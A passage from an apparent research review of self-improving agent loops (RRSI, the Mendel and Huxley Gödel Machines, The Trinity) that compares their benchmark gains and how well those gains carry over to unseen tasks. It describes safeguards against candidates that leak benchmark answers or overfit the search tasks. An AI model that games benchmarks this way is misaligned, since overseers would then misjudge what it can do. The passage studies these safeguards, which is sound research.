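One paper compares an unrestricted loop with RRSI, which limits both what the proposer may change and what the selector may keep. The proposer sees which ideas have already failed, and it may combine several edits early on but fewer later, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. Before a candidate is scored, a critic rejects it if it contains answers, task names or other details specific to the benchmark. This prevents a candidate with leaked answers from earning a high score that would lead later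 proposals to build on it.

The selector also requires

candidate's score ≥ best score so far − δ,

where δ is the normal variation in score, estimated by testing the unchanged starting harness repeatedly. Comparing candidates with the best score so far prevents a series of small losses, each within the noise, from adding up to a large one. If a candidate's gain is larger than δ, its extra running cost must also satisfy

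proportional rise in cost ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score,

where β₀ and β₁ are constants chosen on the search tasks. A small gain therefore can't justify a large increase in computation.

| Version | 120 search tasks | 40 held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Unrestricted loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Limits on the proposer only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
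| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI, with both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted loop's scores of 92.8 and 40.3 come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them is not a fall in performance. Compared with the starting harness, the loop gained 3.4 points on the search tasks, 2.0 on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. A validator using only the 40 held-out legal tasks would have confirmed the gain but would not have shown how much smaller it was on the other benchmarks.

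RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most on other tasks, so choosing between these loops by search score would have meant picking the wrong one for general use. Claude Opus 4.8 served as both proposer and critic, so the improvement did not require a critic from another model family. But the experiment did not include a run with only the critic removed, so the critic's contribution is unknown.

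Model judges graded the legal tasks and at least two of the three other benchmarks, and a shared preference could have affected those scores. A separate experiment in engineering design makes this less worrying, because simulators and test programs graded the work and RRSI gained 4.9 points on the search benchmark and 4.3 on a different one. The larger weakness is that the census records no audited reruns of the loop, so some of the differences in the table could be luck.

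### The Mendel Gödel Machine: smaller gains that persisted

The Mendel Gödel Machine gives the proposer more evidence about why an agent fails. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. An agent can compare its attempts at two tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

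Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, tested it against the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which edits an agent after studying a single failure. Both started from the same agent and had a budget of 200 task evaluations. The researchers evolved agents on 60 Polyglot programming tasks, then froze them and tested them on subsets of two other benchmarks:

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
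|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, unseen | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel agent improved on both outside benchmarks, while the Huxley agent gained almost nothing on one and did worse on the other, although both loops look very successful on the search tasks.

The Mendel agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot but only 10.0 and 13.3 on the unseen benchmarks. Part of the drop may be due to harder tasks rather than overfitting. With its 10-point gain on SWE-bench Pro, the agent still solved 60% more tasks than the starting agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge using few independent runs and small subsets of tasks, so the Huxley agent's 3.4-point loss in particular could be chance.

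They also changed the language model inside an agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting agent solved 45% of the tasks and the evolved one 75%, which suggests that the changes were useful beyond the original model. However, the search had used the same 60 tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of performance on new ones.

A larger share of the gain can carry over to unseen benchmarks. *The Trinity* (2026) evolves agents that work with several kinds of input. Over four rounds, their average score rose by 34.1 points on training benchmarks and 22.0 on unseen ones. The last three rounds contributed 9.4 and 6.4 of those points, so roughly two-thirds of the gain carried over both overall and in the later rounds.

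### What would a direct test require?

The census can't show how much role separation improves a loop, because studies with better validation also differ in their tasks, models and budgets. RRSI's comparison controls for more of these differences, but it varies the limits on the proposer and selector rather than whether the roles are separate. Park and Choi's website pilot compared self-acceptance with a separate judge, but ran each rule only three times. None of these experiments randomly assigned otherwise identical loops to combined or separate roles.

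Such an experiment would give every loop the same starting system and budget, repeat each arrangement many times, and score the final systems with tasks and graders that none of the loops had used. *RSI-Env* (2026) provides part of this setup. It lets researchers change the feedback an improving agent receives while keeping the environment and core resources fixed, and it evaluates the final system independently. Its experiments vary how much direction the agent gets, from a named benchmark with feedback to no stated improvement goal, but a similar setup could vary who scores and accepts the changes.
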